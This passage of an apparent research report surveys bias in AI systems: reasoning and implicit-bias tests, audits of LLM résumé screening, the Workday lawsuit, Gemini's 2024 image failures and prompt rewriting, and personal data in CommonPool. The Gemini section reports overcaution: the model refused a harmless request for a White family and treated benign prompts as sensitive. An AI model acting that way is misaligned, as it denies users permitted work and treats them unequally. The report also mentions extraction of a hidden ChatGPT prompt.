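Post-training can add to the problem. Developers often tune a model using scores from a reward model, a program that imitates human raters. Haq and Saldías cite 2025 work by Mire and colleagues, who found that reward models were about 4% less accurate on AAE and tended to score standard English higher. Tuning a model toward such scores pushes it away from AAE, even if no individual rater dislikes the dialect.

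### Does step-by-step reasoning help?

Many newer models write out intermediate steps before they answer, which might allow them to correct a prejudice before it affects the answer. Researchers have studied this possibility with versions of the Implicit Association Test (IAT), in which people sort words and pictures as fast as they can. Most people sort faster when a pairing fits a stereotype, such as men with careers, than when it goes against one.

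Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, used a version in which a model assigns each word in a list to one of two groups, for example "Ben" or "Julia". Its score is

bias = (share of career words given to Ben) + (share of family words given to Julia) − 1

so 1 is a perfect stereotype, 0 is no preference and −1 is a perfect reversal. They ran 15 stereotypes 50 times each, with and without reasoning.

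| Model family | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | 0.413 | 0.130 |
| Claude | 0.589 | 0.181 |
| Gemini | 0.519 | 0.491 |
| Llama | 0.462 | 0.461 |

Reasoning cut the score by more than two thirds for GPT and Claude and made no significant difference for the others. The Claude result is stronger evidence of reasoning's effect, because Apsel and Jones switched reasoning on and off in the same model, Claude Opus 4.1. For GPT, they had to compare two models, GPT-4.1 and o3.

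They then repeated the test with neutral words, such as "restore" and "cause", that tend to appear near pleasant or unpleasant words. Reasoning did not reduce these associations in any model, so it does not seem to weaken associations learned from co-occurrence in general. More likely, it lets some models apply what post-training taught them about race and gender.

Jia, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models*, found that reasoning did not significantly reduce implicit bias across ten models. The disagreement could be due to a different choice of models, since the effect varies so much between them. Models with stronger implicit associations in these word tests also made more discriminatory choices in medical decision tasks, which connects the tests to allocative harm.

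In *Implicit Bias-Like Patterns in Reasoning Models*, Lee and Lai (2025) measured how much models reason rather than what they answer. They instructed models to sort names by a rule that either fit a stereotype ("men as related to career") or reversed it, and counted the tokens each model wrote before answering. In one example, a model wrote 64 tokens for the name "Steve" under the stereotypical rule and 192 under the reversed one.

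OpenAI's o3-mini used 53% more tokens on average when the rule went against an association. DeepSeek-R1, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen-3 8B mostly showed the same pattern. For race and gender, Claude 3.7 Sonnet instead used more tokens when the rule followed an association, and its reasoning often included remarks that the task looked like an Implicit Association Test. About 85% of o3-mini's refusals came when the rule reversed a stereotype, while 84% of Claude's came when the rule followed one.

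A model can use more tokens and still sort "Steve" correctly, so extra tokens are not in themselves unfair. All five models also used more tokens to pair flowers with unpleasant words and insects with pleasant ones, so part of the effect comes from following an odd instruction. Lee and Lai's results are compatible with those of Apsel and Jones, because a model may need more tokens to go against a stereotype and still give a fairer answer.

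Both studies used names or labels, rather than dialect, to indicate group membership. In Apsel and Jones's test, reasoning helped most with race and guilt, where the stereotype is well known, and least with skin tone, where words like "dark" have other meanings. Grammar is a subtler cue than a name or label, so a model that reasons about a speaker of AAE may never detect that race is involved.

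## Language models that screen job applicants

Hiring is the clearest case of allocative harm, because a screening tool that favours one group takes interviews away from another. Employers can use a language model to rank résumés against a job description, accept or reject each one, or suggest a salary. Researchers have tested all of these uses, and their results disagree even on which group the models favour.

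### Identical résumés with different names

Economists developed the standard experiment on hiring bias to study human employers. In a study published in 2004, Bertrand and Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with invented résumés, some under names common among White Americans and others under names common among Black Americans. The résumés with White names received 50% more callbacks. Kline, Rose and Walters later sent about 83,000 applications to 108 large companies. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) puts the callback gap in that study at 1.6 percentage points within employers.

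In an audit of a language model, the model evaluates résumés as an employer would. The résumés come in pairs that are identical except for the name, so a consistent difference in how the model treats them must come from the name.

The usual American yardstick for such differences is the four-fifths rule, which comes from guidelines of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, a federal agency. It uses the ratio

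selection rate of the group selected less often / selection rate of the group selected more often

and treats a value below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. The table applies it to two imaginary screeners.

| Screener | White applicants selected | Black applicants selected | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective | 60 of 200 (30%) | 42 of 200 (21%) | 9 points | 0.70 |
| Lenient | 180 of 200 (90%) | 162 of 200 (81%) | 9 points | 0.90 |

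The gap is the same for both screeners, but only the selective one fails. The lenient one passes even though it rejects Black applicants almost twice as often as White applicants (19% against 10%). The employers in the 2004 study would also have failed, with a ratio of 1/1.5, or 0.67. Kaya and Bogers (2026) stress in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* that the rule is only a rule of thumb and may not suit other countries.

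### A preference for White names

In *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, Wilson and Caliskan (2024) tested three embedding models. Such models represent texts numerically and can rank résumés by how close their representations are to a job description's. All three descend from Mistral 7B, a generative model that developers adapted for comparing texts.

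The study added names to 554 résumés, used language models to compare them with 571 job descriptions, and selected the closest-matching 10% of résumés for each job. It tested three models on each of nine occupations, which gave 27 tests for race and 27 for gender. White names had a significant advantage in 85.1% of the race tests and Black names in 8.6%. Male names had an advantage in 51.9% of the gender tests and female names in 11.1%. White male names had an advantage over Black male names in all 27 tests that compared them.

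These percentages are shares of tests rather than applicants. They show how consistent the preference was but not how large, so one cannot apply the four-fifths rule to them.

The result for race also depends on how common the names are. Wilson and Caliskan originally chose White names that appear about 5.5 times as often in web text as the Black male names, to mirror the US population. When they used White names that were exactly as common as the Black ones, the preference reversed, with Black names having the advantage in 51.9% of tests and White names in 22.2%. The models may have been penalising names more for being rare than for being Black. The outcome is the same for an applicant with a rare name, but the remedy might be different.

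### A preference for Black and female candidates

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) had generative models decide whether to interview job candidates. They tested commercial models, including GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and four open ones. Each prompt used one of four wordings to tell the models not to discriminate. When the prompt was short and simple, the models followed this instruction and treated demographic groups almost equally.

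The researchers then made the task more realistic by adding a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. When given details about Meta, the three commercial models selected Black candidates for interviews 6 to 9 percentage points more often than White candidates with the same résumé. The gap for Mistral Small 24B, an open model, rose from 2 points to 11. Across all settings, gaps reached 12 points and always favoured Black over White candidates and women over men.

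Meta's description praises diversity, which might explain the direction of the gap, but the gap persisted when Karvonen and Marks removed that praise. The models may also have been overcorrecting in response to the instructions against discrimination. The main results cannot show whether they were, because all of these scenarios included those instructions.

Having the models reason before answering removed the racial gap in the Meta setting, but the gap returned when the prompt also asked for only the top 10% of candidates. For 63 résumés, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when only the candidate's apparent race or gender changed, and its written reasoning never mentioned either. Removing names would not be enough to prevent this bias, because the models also favoured candidates who listed an alumni group from a historically Black college.

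A more reliable remedy was to edit the open models' internal activity. The researchers found a direction u along which this activity differs between, for example, Black and White candidates, and changed each activity vector v to

v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

Here v·u is the candidate's position along the direction, and b is the midpoint between the two groups' averages. If one group averages 3 and the other 1, the edit moves every candidate to 2, and the model can no longer use that direction to tell the groups apart. After the edit, the remaining gaps were typically under 1 point and always under 2.5. Scores on a general-knowledge test fell by at most half a point for two of the models, but by 3.7 points for the smallest. An employer who rents a commercial model usually cannot make this edit, because it requires access to the model's internal activity.

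### Audits from 2026

Gao and colleagues ran a larger test on 14 models released between May 2023 and April 2026. They wrote about 24,000 pairs of profiles for 6,006 real job postings and asked each model for a one-word decision on each profile. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the only model from 2023, selected White names 2.12 points more often than Black names. Among the 13 later models, nine significantly favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and four showed no clear preference. GPT-3.5 Turbo also favoured men, while ten of the 12 later models tested for gender bias favoured women.

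The table applies the four-fifths rule to four of these results. The rates are approximate because they combine each model's gap with an overall selection rate that the study rounds to a whole percentage.

| Model | Comparison | Selection rates | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (2023) | White / Black | 92.1% / 89.9% | 0.98 |
| Claude 3 Haiku (2024) | Men / women | 22.1% / 27.9% | 0.79 |
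| Llama 3.1 8B (2024) | White / Black | 40.5% / 43.5% | 0.93 |
| GPT-5.4-mini (2026) | White / Black | 77.9% / 78.1% | 1.00 |

Claude 3 Haiku's preference for women is the only result in the study below the 0.8 threshold. GPT-3.5 Turbo passed easily because it accepted nearly everyone, but it rejected applicants with Black names about a quarter more often than those with White names.

Gao and colleagues suggest that a common cause in post-training moved the models towards both Black and female candidates, because the race and gender gaps are correlated across models. In their published figures, the correlation is only about 0.3 and disappears when GPT-3.5 Turbo is excluded. Claude 3 Haiku had by far the largest preference for women but no significant racial gap. GPT-oss-120b selected 13% of candidates in the race test and 45% in the gender test, a difference that Gao and colleagues do not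 explain. Comparisons within each pair are still valid, but a model's overall strictness was evidently less stable than the researchers assumed.

Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, found the opposite pattern in an audit of salary estimates rather than hiring decisions. They made male and female versions of 2,484 résumés and gave them to five models, each in two recruiting roles. In all ten combinations, the average salary estimate was higher for the male versions, by 0.98% to 2.82%.

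The men's résumés also used words such as "decisive", and the women's used words such as "empathetic", to imitate how people often describe men and women. Much of the original gap came from this wording. With the same descriptions in both versions, the male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models when they acted as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four when they acted as a senior expert.

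Audits that compare only résumés with names can miss the effect of having a name at all. In *Fairness Is Not Enough*, a 2025 audit that included résumés without names, a Gemini model gave one underqualified résumé a lower score when it carried a Black, Hispanic or White name than when it had none. The wording of the job advertisement also matters. In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), six models played job seekers and rated their interest in a job from 1 to 10. When the advertisements used subtly exclusionary language, models playing Black job seekers gave the lowest scores, about 6.8 for both women and men.

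### Why the corpus does not settle the direction

In these audits, the embedding models mostly favoured White names, while most of the newer generative models favoured Black names, even though the models learned from broadly similar web text. If they had simply copied the hiring patterns described on the web, they should all have shown roughly the same preference, so a hiring bias cannot be inferred from the training text alone.

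Post-training is the most likely reason for the reversal. Developers train embedding models to match texts, whereas they tune chatbots on human judgements that probably penalise open prejudice. But GPT-3.5 Turbo was also trained with human feedback, and it still favoured White names. It is the only model from 2023 in the panel, so the panel offers little evidence of a trend across generations. A better test would give the same pairs of résumés to one model before and after its post-training.

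Results also depend on the prompt and the task. In Gao and colleagues' study, GPT-4o mini selected women 1.85 points more often than men. But when Keita and colleagues prompted it to act as an ordinary recruiter, it estimated salaries that averaged $899 more for the male versions. The difference in wording between those versions may explain part of this contradiction, but the studies also set different tasks, a yes-or-no decision and a salary estimate. A model that passes an audit on one task may still be biased on another. Fair treatment of names also doesn't guarantee fair treatment of dialects, since the models that Hofmann and colleagues tested linked African American English with less prestigious jobs.

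### Age and gender in generated résumés

When a language model writes a résumé, it shows a bias that closely resembles patterns on the web. In *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025) first examined nearly 1.4 million images and videos from sites including Google, Wikipedia and YouTube. Women looked younger than men on every site, although the US census shows no systematic age difference between working women and men. The age gap was wider for prestigious and well-paid occupations.

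Language models contained the same association. In GPT-2 Large, an early model trained without human feedback, the more strongly a word such as "intern" or "chairman" was associated with men, the more strongly it was associated with older people (a correlation of 0.87 over 3,495 words and phrases for kinds of people).

The researchers then had GPT-4o mini write 34,560 résumés for 54 occupations, using male and female names matched for popularity and perceived age. On average, the women in the résumés were 1.6 years younger than the men, had graduated 1.3 years more recently and had 0.9 years less experience. The prompts contained only a name and an occupation, so these differences came from the model.

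When GPT-4o mini scored the résumés from 1 to 100, older applicants did better, and each additional year of age raised a man's score by about 0.04 points more than a woman's, a difference of only 1.2 points over 30 years. Older men received the highest scores, but young women scored higher than young men, so the model did not favor men at every age. The résumés in this part of the study were not identical. Older applicants had different careers, and some of their advantage may reflect the experience that the model had given them.

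Guilbeault and colleagues did not have GPT-4o mini's training data, so they could not trace the bias to particular pages. The most plausible explanation is still that the model inherited the association from its training data, because the same association appears in web images, in a model trained without human feedback and in a newer model trained with it. Developers have probably done less to correct this bias than to correct racial preferences, and a model that invents a career must base the age or graduation date on patterns it has learned.

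### Do human reviewers correct the software?

Many employers leave the final decision to a person, assuming that the person will catch biased recommendations. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues tested this assumption with 528 Americans. For each job, participants had four minutes to choose three of five candidates to interview. Two candidates were White and two were Asian, Black or Hispanic. These four were all men with similar qualifications, and the fifth candidate was unsuitable. The researchers simulated the AI recommendations to control the bias.

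The table shows how likely participants were to choose more White than non-White candidates.

| AI recommendation | High-status jobs | Low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Only White candidates | 90% | 85% |
| Mostly White candidates | 75% | 70% |
| None | 49% | 41% |
| Mostly non-White candidates | 25% | 23% |
| Only non-White candidates | 9% | 14% |

When the software's recommendations were moderately biased, people's choices did not differ from them by a statistically significant amount. People resisted slightly when the bias was extreme. Even participants who called the recommendations poor were 44.6% less likely to favour White candidates for high-status jobs when the software recommended only non-White ones.

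Participants had to choose three of four serious candidates who were about equally good, so the software's recommendation was a convenient way to break a tie. Most participants also had little or no experience of hiring. Professional recruiters who see clear differences between candidates might follow the recommendations less often. In the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), Aylin Caliskan, one of the researchers, said that real hiring data are almost impossible to obtain.

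Kaya and Bogers analysed nearly 59,000 searches on Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, where professional recruiters could look at a list of recommended candidates or skip it and search for themselves. The software's lists were the least fair to women and men. The recruiters' lists were fairer, and the fairest came from recruiters who checked the recommendations first and then searched for more people.

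Several differences could explain this more encouraging result. Jobindex hides candidates' names, photos and gender, and its recruiters routinely look at about a hundred CVs per job. The recruiters also decide when to use the recommendations, so the jobs in the two groups may differ. The software is not generative; it is a matching model that scores a CV against a job advertisement. Human review can evidently help, but employers cannot assume it will.

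### The Workday case

Courts are considering who is responsible when hiring software appears to discriminate. The main American case began in 2023, when Derek Mobley sued Workday, a company that sells personnel software. He claimed that its algorithm discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled (WSB-TV, *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings*, 2026). He says it blocked him from more than 100 jobs before employers had considered him (Hale, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening*, 2026).

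In May 2025, the court provisionally allowed other applicants to join the age claim, and more than 15,000 have done so. *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026) reports that a federal judge refused in June 2026 to dismiss discrimination claims against the company. That decision lets the claims proceed but does not establish that the software discriminates.

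The case may not involve a generative model. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes the three disputed features from Workday's court filings. Candidate Skills Match compares a résumé with a job posting, Spotlight measures how well an application fits a vacancy, and Fetch finds past applicants for recruiters. As described, these features match or rank applications and do not generate text. They might use embeddings like those Wilson and Caliskan tested, or some other method. Audits of chatbots are therefore weak evidence about whether Workday's products are biased.

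On 10 November 2026, Workday asked the court to break up the group of applicants suing over age and to reject broader class actions over race, sex, age and disability, which it says could include millions of applicants. It argues that it made none of the hiring decisions, that two companies built the features using different data, and that each customer configures them separately.

The last point is somewhat persuasive, since the experiments with generative models show that changing the context can change a bias. But it also weakens any defence based on a single favourable audit, because a tool that is fair as one customer configures it may be unfair as another does. The hearing on the age group is set for 9 March 2027, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026).

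## Google's 2024 Gemini images and the limits of correction

A developer's attempt to correct an inherited bias can also go wrong. At the start of February 2024, Google began letting users of its chatbot Gemini create pictures of people. Within three weeks, users were sharing plainly false results. The Verge's *Google apologizes for “missing the mark” after Gemini generated racially diverse Nazis* (2024) described US Founding Fathers and Nazi-era German soldiers drawn as people of colour. The Washington Post's *Google takes down Gemini AI image generator* (2024) also described an image of a female pope.

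Gemini also refused ordinary requests. Fox Business' *Google apologizes after new Gemini AI refuses to show pictures* describes an exchange in which a user asked for a picture of a White family. Gemini replied that it could not make images that specify ethnicity or race, but it produced a picture when asked for a Black family.

On 22 February, Google said it had paused generating all images of people, according to a statement quoted by Fortune (2024). Sundar Pichai, its chief executive, told staff that some responses had shown bias and that this was "completely unacceptable", according to NPR (2024).

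The day after the pause, a Google senior vice-president explained the failure in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024). He described two problems. First, Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people, because its users live all over the world and someone who asks for football players may not want them all to be of one ethnicity, but this tuning did not account for prompts that clearly should not produce a range. Second, the model had over time become much more cautious than Google intended and treated harmless prompts as sensitive.

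The first problem explains the images of soldiers, and the second explains the refusals. But a model that was too cautious in general should have refused to show Black families as often as White ones, and Raghavan does not explain why it didn't.

Google announced on 28 August 2024 that Gemini would again generate images of people, as Axios reported that day in *Google updates Gemini's AI image creator and resumes generating people* (2024). Gemini now used a new image model, Imagen 3, and at first only paying customers writing in English could use the feature. Google's *New in Gemini* mentions technical improvements, better test sets and adversarial testing, but not how the system decides whom to draw. Google still barred photorealistic images of identifiable people and all depictions of minors. Free users began to get the feature in February 2025, according to an article by Tess Ryan.

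### Hidden prompt rewriting

Raghavan mentioned only "tuning", but outside observers suspected hidden prompt rewriting, in which a language model expands the user's request before the image model receives it. A user might type "a doctor", and the image model might receive "a South Asian woman working as a doctor in a bright clinic". The user usually does not see the longer prompt.

Most prompt rewriting has nothing to do with diversity. It adds detail that short prompts leave out, which tends to make better pictures. When Baum and Villasenor (2024), in *Rendering misrepresentation*, asked OpenAI's DALL-E 3 for a banana, the system first wrote a description of a ripe, unpeeled banana on a white background.

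OpenAI used a similar method to correct bias before the Gemini affair, announcing it in July 2022 in *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2*. The method applied to prompts that describe a person without giving race or gender, such as "firefighter". OpenAI did not explain how it worked, but Ars Technica's *Google's hidden AI diversity prompts lead to outcry over historically inaccurate images* (2024) describes it as inserting words like "Black" or "female" into the prompt without telling the user.

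The evidence that Gemini did the same is indirect. Ars Technica mentions a user who got Gemini to describe such a system, but chatbots often describe their own workings wrongly. In an exchange preserved by Know Your Meme, a user asked for the founders of Fairchild Semiconductor, and Gemini referred to the "diverse ethnicities and genders you mentioned", although the user had mentioned none.

Tom's Guide's *Google made Gemini an 'over cautious' middle manager* reports that ImageFX, another Google tool built on the same image model, drew historically accurate people. The fault therefore probably lay in something Gemini added to the model. This may have been prompt rewriting, but Margaret Mitchell, a former co-lead of Google's ethical AI team, told The Washington Post that Google might instead have been prioritizing images showing darker skin.

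### Why the rule fails for a soldier

A simple rewriting rule checks whether a prompt names a race or gender and adds one if it doesn't. It would add a race to both "a doctor" and "a German soldier in 1943". Doctors of every race exist, so varied pictures of them are accurate. But nearly all German soldiers in 1943 were white, and the rule misses this because it doesn't consider what the country and date imply.

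An instruction once used in ChatGPT suggests how often such a rule would fail. *ChatGPT image bias* (Popular AI, 2026) describes instructions that Derek Leben extracted in December 2023, which told the model to assign different ancestries with "EQUAL probability". The instruction was gone a month later. If a rule like this chose among five ancestries, one of them White, four out of five soldiers would be non-White on average, and a picture of four soldiers would show only White men 0.2⁴ = 0.0016 of the time, or about once in 600 pictures.

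The same rule would make four out of five doctors non-White. No single picture would be false, but the share would not match the medical workforce of most countries. The rule in effect applies one reference distribution to every prompt.

Ars Technica suggested that Google could switch off the diversity instruction for historical subjects. That would help with the soldiers, but present-day prompts have the same problem. Baum and Villasenor give the example of street scenes in Reykjavik and Tokyo, which should look different. A good rule has to take into account what each prompt implies about the people in it.

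### Changing the training data

Developers can intervene at stages other than prompt rewriting, the earliest of which is the training corpus. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* describes how the company filtered violent and sexual images out of its training data and then had to correct a bias the filter had caused.

OpenAI trained two copies of an earlier generator, GLIDE, with identical settings, one on the original data and one on the filtered data. For the prompt "a ceo", the first produced more men than women, and the second produced almost only men, though OpenAI gives no percentages. This kind of controlled retraining is missing for LAION-400M.

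The filter had reduced the frequency of "woman" in captions by 14% and "man" by 6%. If the two words had been equally common at first, women's share would have fallen only from 50% to about 48%. Such a small overall change can hardly explain the result for chief executives. The filter may have removed many more women from some kinds of picture than from others, or the generator may have exaggerated the change.

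To repair the imbalance, OpenAI trained a classifier to estimate the probability p that an image came from the unfiltered dataset instead of the filtered one. Each remaining image then received the weight

w = p / (1 − p)

An image with p = 0.8 resembles images the filter often removed, so it counts four times as much in training. With these weights, the frequencies of "man" and "woman" were within 1% of their original values, and the retrained model behaved much more like the one trained on unfiltered data.

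Reweighting changes what the model learns, but OpenAI used it to match the original dataset, in which chief executives were already mostly men. It therefore removed only the bias that the filter had added. Reweighting may also increase memorisation, because a weight of four works much like four copies of an image, and the same OpenAI post links duplicated images to memorisation. OpenAI does not report whether reweighting had this effect.

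### Post-training

Developers can also adjust a finished model, which costs far less than training a new one. Smith and colleagues describe methods that train a small set of additional weights until the mix of people in the images approaches a chosen distribution, and others that edit particular associations, such as between a job and a gender. They warn that researchers often test these methods with their own measures, which can hide damage elsewhere.

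Post-training changes what a model has learned, but the change may not carry over to other tasks. For example, Kondapally and colleagues' fine-tuning against dialect bias widened the gap on most traits when the model compared two texts side by side.

### Measuring the effect of rewriting

Rewriting prompts takes little computation and can have a large effect, though it leaves the image model unchanged. After introducing its technique for DALL-E 2 in 2022, OpenAI found that users were 12 times as likely to say that the images included people of diverse backgrounds. The company did not publish the underlying rates, so the increase could have been from 1% to 12% or from 8% to 96%.

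OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) reports that, without correction, DALL-E 3 tended to draw people who looked White, female and young. OpenAI tested several ways of rewriting users' prompts and scored each on how well it followed the company's guidelines. The score was 60.8 before OpenAI tuned the rewriting instructions, 64.0 afterwards, and 77.1 when a second language model also revised the prompt. These scores are meaningful only relative to one another. OpenAI released the version that scored 64.0 because of trade-offs that included speed, so users got about a fifth of the improvement achieved in testing.

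The model's defaults return when prompt rewriting does not specify diversity. In Baum and Villasenor's tests of DALL-E 3, the system added the word "diverse" to the prompt "a group of rich people" but not to "rich people". Even with the added word, slightly fewer than half of 20 images showed much variety of skin tone. For "a successful person", the rewritten prompts did not mention race, gender or age, and all 20 images showed someone who looked White, male and young.

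Rewriting a prompt can also change what the user asked for. Early versions of DALL-E 3 sometimes added people to a scene or gave human characteristics to nonhuman things. Popular AI cites a study in which 1,891 participants used DALL-E 2 or DALL-E 3 to reproduce a target image. Automatic rewriting reduced DALL-E 3's advantage over DALL-E 2 by 58%. This figure covers rewriting in general, so it does not measure the effect of diversity instructions.

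Wan, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation*, measured how much those instructions reduced historical accuracy. They asked DALL-E 3 to draw participants in real historical events and used a face classifier to sort the people in the images into seven racial groups. Accuracy in the table is the share of the seven groups that an image correctly included or left out. The last column gives the average number of groups shown beyond the number that took part, converted from the paper's measure of excess diversity.

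| Prompt | Accuracy | Extra groups per image |
|---|---|---|
| No added instruction | 64.9% | 1.3 |
| Instruction to show diverse groups | 56.6% | 2.0 |
| Same instruction, plus facts recalled by a language model | 66.1% | 1.5 |
| Same instruction, plus facts retrieved from Wikipedia | 68.6% | 1.0 |

The instruction made the images less accurate, but they were often wrong even without it. Some of the errors must come from the classifier, since misreading one face can make it count a group that isn't in the image. OpenAI's own prompt rewriting might also have affected the first row, though an older version of Stable Diffusion scored about the same, 63.7%, without a chatbot rewriting its prompts.

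The last two rows are encouraging. When the system first considered who had taken part in the event, it was slightly more accurate, even with the diversity instruction, than it was with no instruction at all. However, this requires an extra step for every picture, and the accuracy of the results depends on the facts that the language model recalls or finds.

### Steering during generation

A developer can also intervene while the image is being generated. DALL-E 3 sometimes produced sexualised images, especially of women, from innocent prompts. When a classifier detected such an image, the system reran the prompt and used the classifier to steer each step of generation away from similar results. On prompts chosen to provoke the problem, the released system produced sexualised images 0.7% of the time. OpenAI does not give the earlier rate, and the 0.7% figure reflects all the system's safeguards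 combined.

Smith and colleagues describe similar methods for race and gender, which push the emerging image toward a target distribution. The extra calculations at each step make generation slower. A classifier can detect whether a single image is too sexual, but to correct a skew across many images, the developer first has to decide what share of engineers, for example, should be women. Steering does not change the model's weights, so the old skew returns when the developer switches it off.

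### Whose preference?

Many critics saw Gemini's images as a political preference imposed on users. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Gemini Incident Continues*, stresses that Gemini responded to requests for pictures of White people with a scolding but readily fulfilled requests for other races. These refusals are stronger evidence for the criticism than the images of soldiers. A crude rule can produce a Black soldier in Hitler's army without anyone wanting that result, and Raghavan writes that Google did not want it. But someone who asks for a White family has already specified the race, so refusing that request while fulfilling one for a Black family is unequal treatment, whatever Google intended.

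The Australian Academy of the Humanities takes the opposing view, that conservative commentators used technical errors as evidence of an ideological agenda. The historical errors seem to have been accidental, but they came from a deliberate design choice. Jack Krawczyk, who led the product, said that Google designs its image generation to reflect its users around the world. Google's user base is one possible reference distribution, and preferring it to others is a value judgement. People other than conservatives also objected to the images. Ars Technica cites The Verge's point that some of the images erased the history of racial and gender discrimination.

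Leaving the defaults alone also imposes a preference on users, as the 20 pictures of "a successful person" illustrate. Smith and colleagues argue that both equal shares and real-world statistics are value claims that researchers should defend, and the same applies to accepting whatever the corpus produces. Once a company has measured the skew and releases the product anyway, it is much harder to argue that it is less responsible for allowing a default nobody wrote than for choosing a correction. The defaults also depend on earlier decisions, such as OpenAI's filter for sexual images, which unintentionally increased the share of men in pictures of chief executives.

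The argument has since reached American policy, in an order on ideological neutrality. Developers can improve on Gemini without settling it. A system can follow a user's explicit request whatever race it names, and it can show the user any details it has added. Both measures would make it easier for users to reject a default, whichever one the company chose.

### What current systems disclose

OpenAI now tells developers that its main chat model automatically revises image prompts, and it returns the revised text in a field called "revised_prompt". Developers can use this field to check whether the system added a race or gender, but it does not contain the instructions that led to the change.

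Rewriting and drawing are now less clearly separate. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) introduced image generation built into the chat model itself. According to Popular AI, OpenAI acknowledged at the time that its demographic choices might not match particular cultures or regions, and said the system should follow users' explicit preferences.

Later documents contain less on the subject. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes a "thinking mode" that researches and develops basic prompts and can turn unsafe requests into safe ones. The card has no section on who appears in an image when the prompt doesn't specify. The *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* has no section on demographic representation or prompt rewriting. OpenAI has since published a card for version 2.6.

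Google says its Nano Banana Pro image model uses reasoning to follow complex instructions. In Balestrio's test, the later Gemini model produced no images labelled as Black, so it seems to have lacked whatever correction Google applied in 2024.

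## Personal data in the CommonPool image dataset

Changing who appears in the images a model generates does not remove personal data from its training corpus. A crawler that copies a web page also copies any home address, passport scan or family photograph on it. A model trained on this material might reproduce it, guess private facts from it or make false statements about the people concerned.

CommonPool, where a CLIP filter favoured images of men, is one of the few web-scale datasets that outsiders can inspect. Its creators drew 12.8 billion image-text pairs from Common Crawl snapshots made between 2014 and 2022, and released them in April 2023 as a table of image URLs and alt text. They intended it for academic research, but its licence allows commercial use. By 2025, users had downloaded it and its smaller versions 2.2 million times. Nobody outside the companies that develop commercial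 models knows which ones were trained on it.

In *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025), Hong, Hutson and colleagues searched CommonPool for personal data. Rachel Hong also led the 2024 study of the filter.

### Résumés, identity documents and locations

The researchers downloaded a random 0.1% of the dataset, or 12.8 million pairs, in April 2025. About a fifth of the pictures no longer loaded. Software read the text inside the rest and flagged possible names and identity numbers. It often mistook random digits for account numbers, so the researchers checked flagged items by eye and counted only those they could confirm. They then scaled up:

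estimate = (x / n) × N

Here x is the number of confirmed items, n is the number of pairs in the sample, and N is the number of pairs in the full dataset (12.8 billion).

A keyword search for résumés produced 3,634 images that still loaded. Of these, 805 showed a legible document that was not obviously fake. The researchers counted a résumé only if they could also find a public profile or news article that matched it in at least three details, such as job title, city and school. That left 168 résumés, which scales to 168,000 in the full dataset (95% confidence interval: 136,000 to 200,000).

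The paper's headline figure of "at least 136,000" is the lower end of that interval. The true number is probably much higher, because the search used English terms and the matching excluded anyone without a public profile. All 805 documents would scale to about 800,000, though some of those documents may describe people who don't exist.

Most of the 168 résumés listed a phone number, an email address and a physical address. Some also listed the applicant's religion, race, disability or criminal record. Others contained details about third parties, such as referees' phone numbers and children's dates of birth.

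The sample also included passports, driving licences, birth certificates, US social security numbers and credit cards with their security codes. Hong and colleagues do not estimate how many such documents the full dataset contains. They traced one social security number to a military document that an account in the person's name had posted on social media. CommonPool's copy came from a different website, so deleting the original post would not have removed that copy.

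Photographs can also carry hidden location data, which many people do not know they are sharing. About 102,000 images in the sample had a location field. In a check of 5,000 of these, 28.6% had precise coordinates. At that rate, roughly 29 million images in CommonPool reveal exactly where they were taken. About 6% of the images with precise coordinates also had a full name in their hidden data.

### Faces that the blurring missed

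CommonPool's creators tried to protect people's privacy by running a face detector called SCRFD over the images. The standard download program blurs every face the detector found. Models trained on the blurred images performed about as well as models trained on the originals. But users can turn the blurring off, and the stored face positions would help anyone who wanted to extract the faces.

Hong and colleagues ran Amazon's Rekognition, a commercial detector, on 100,000 random images to see what SCRFD had missed. Rekognition reported a face in 1,445 images where SCRFD had found none. The researchers looked at all of them and found real human faces in 854, drawings in 357 and no face in 234. At that rate, SCRFD missed real faces in an estimated 109 million images across the full dataset, with an interval of 100 to 119 million.

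Rekognition found faces in about 19,000 of the 100,000 images, so SCRFD missed every face in roughly one image in twenty. Most of the missed faces were smaller than 20 by 20 pixels, too small to identify easily. However, 52 of the 854 images came with a name, and 48 clearly showed a child under 13. The estimate also leaves out images in which SCRFD found only some of the faces.

The researchers then compared 400 images with a blurred face and 400 with a missed one, each showing a single person.

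| Measure | Blurred faces | Missed faces |
|---|---|---|
| Average pixel brightness | 119.6 | 98.2 |
| Share that Rekognition labelled female | 42% | 33% |
| Average age according to Rekognition | 34.3 | 26.2 |

The missed faces were darker, younger and more often male. Earlier research has found that face detectors do worse on darker skin, which could explain the difference in brightness, but poor lighting could also explain it. The missed faces were also much smaller, which could account for some of the other differences.

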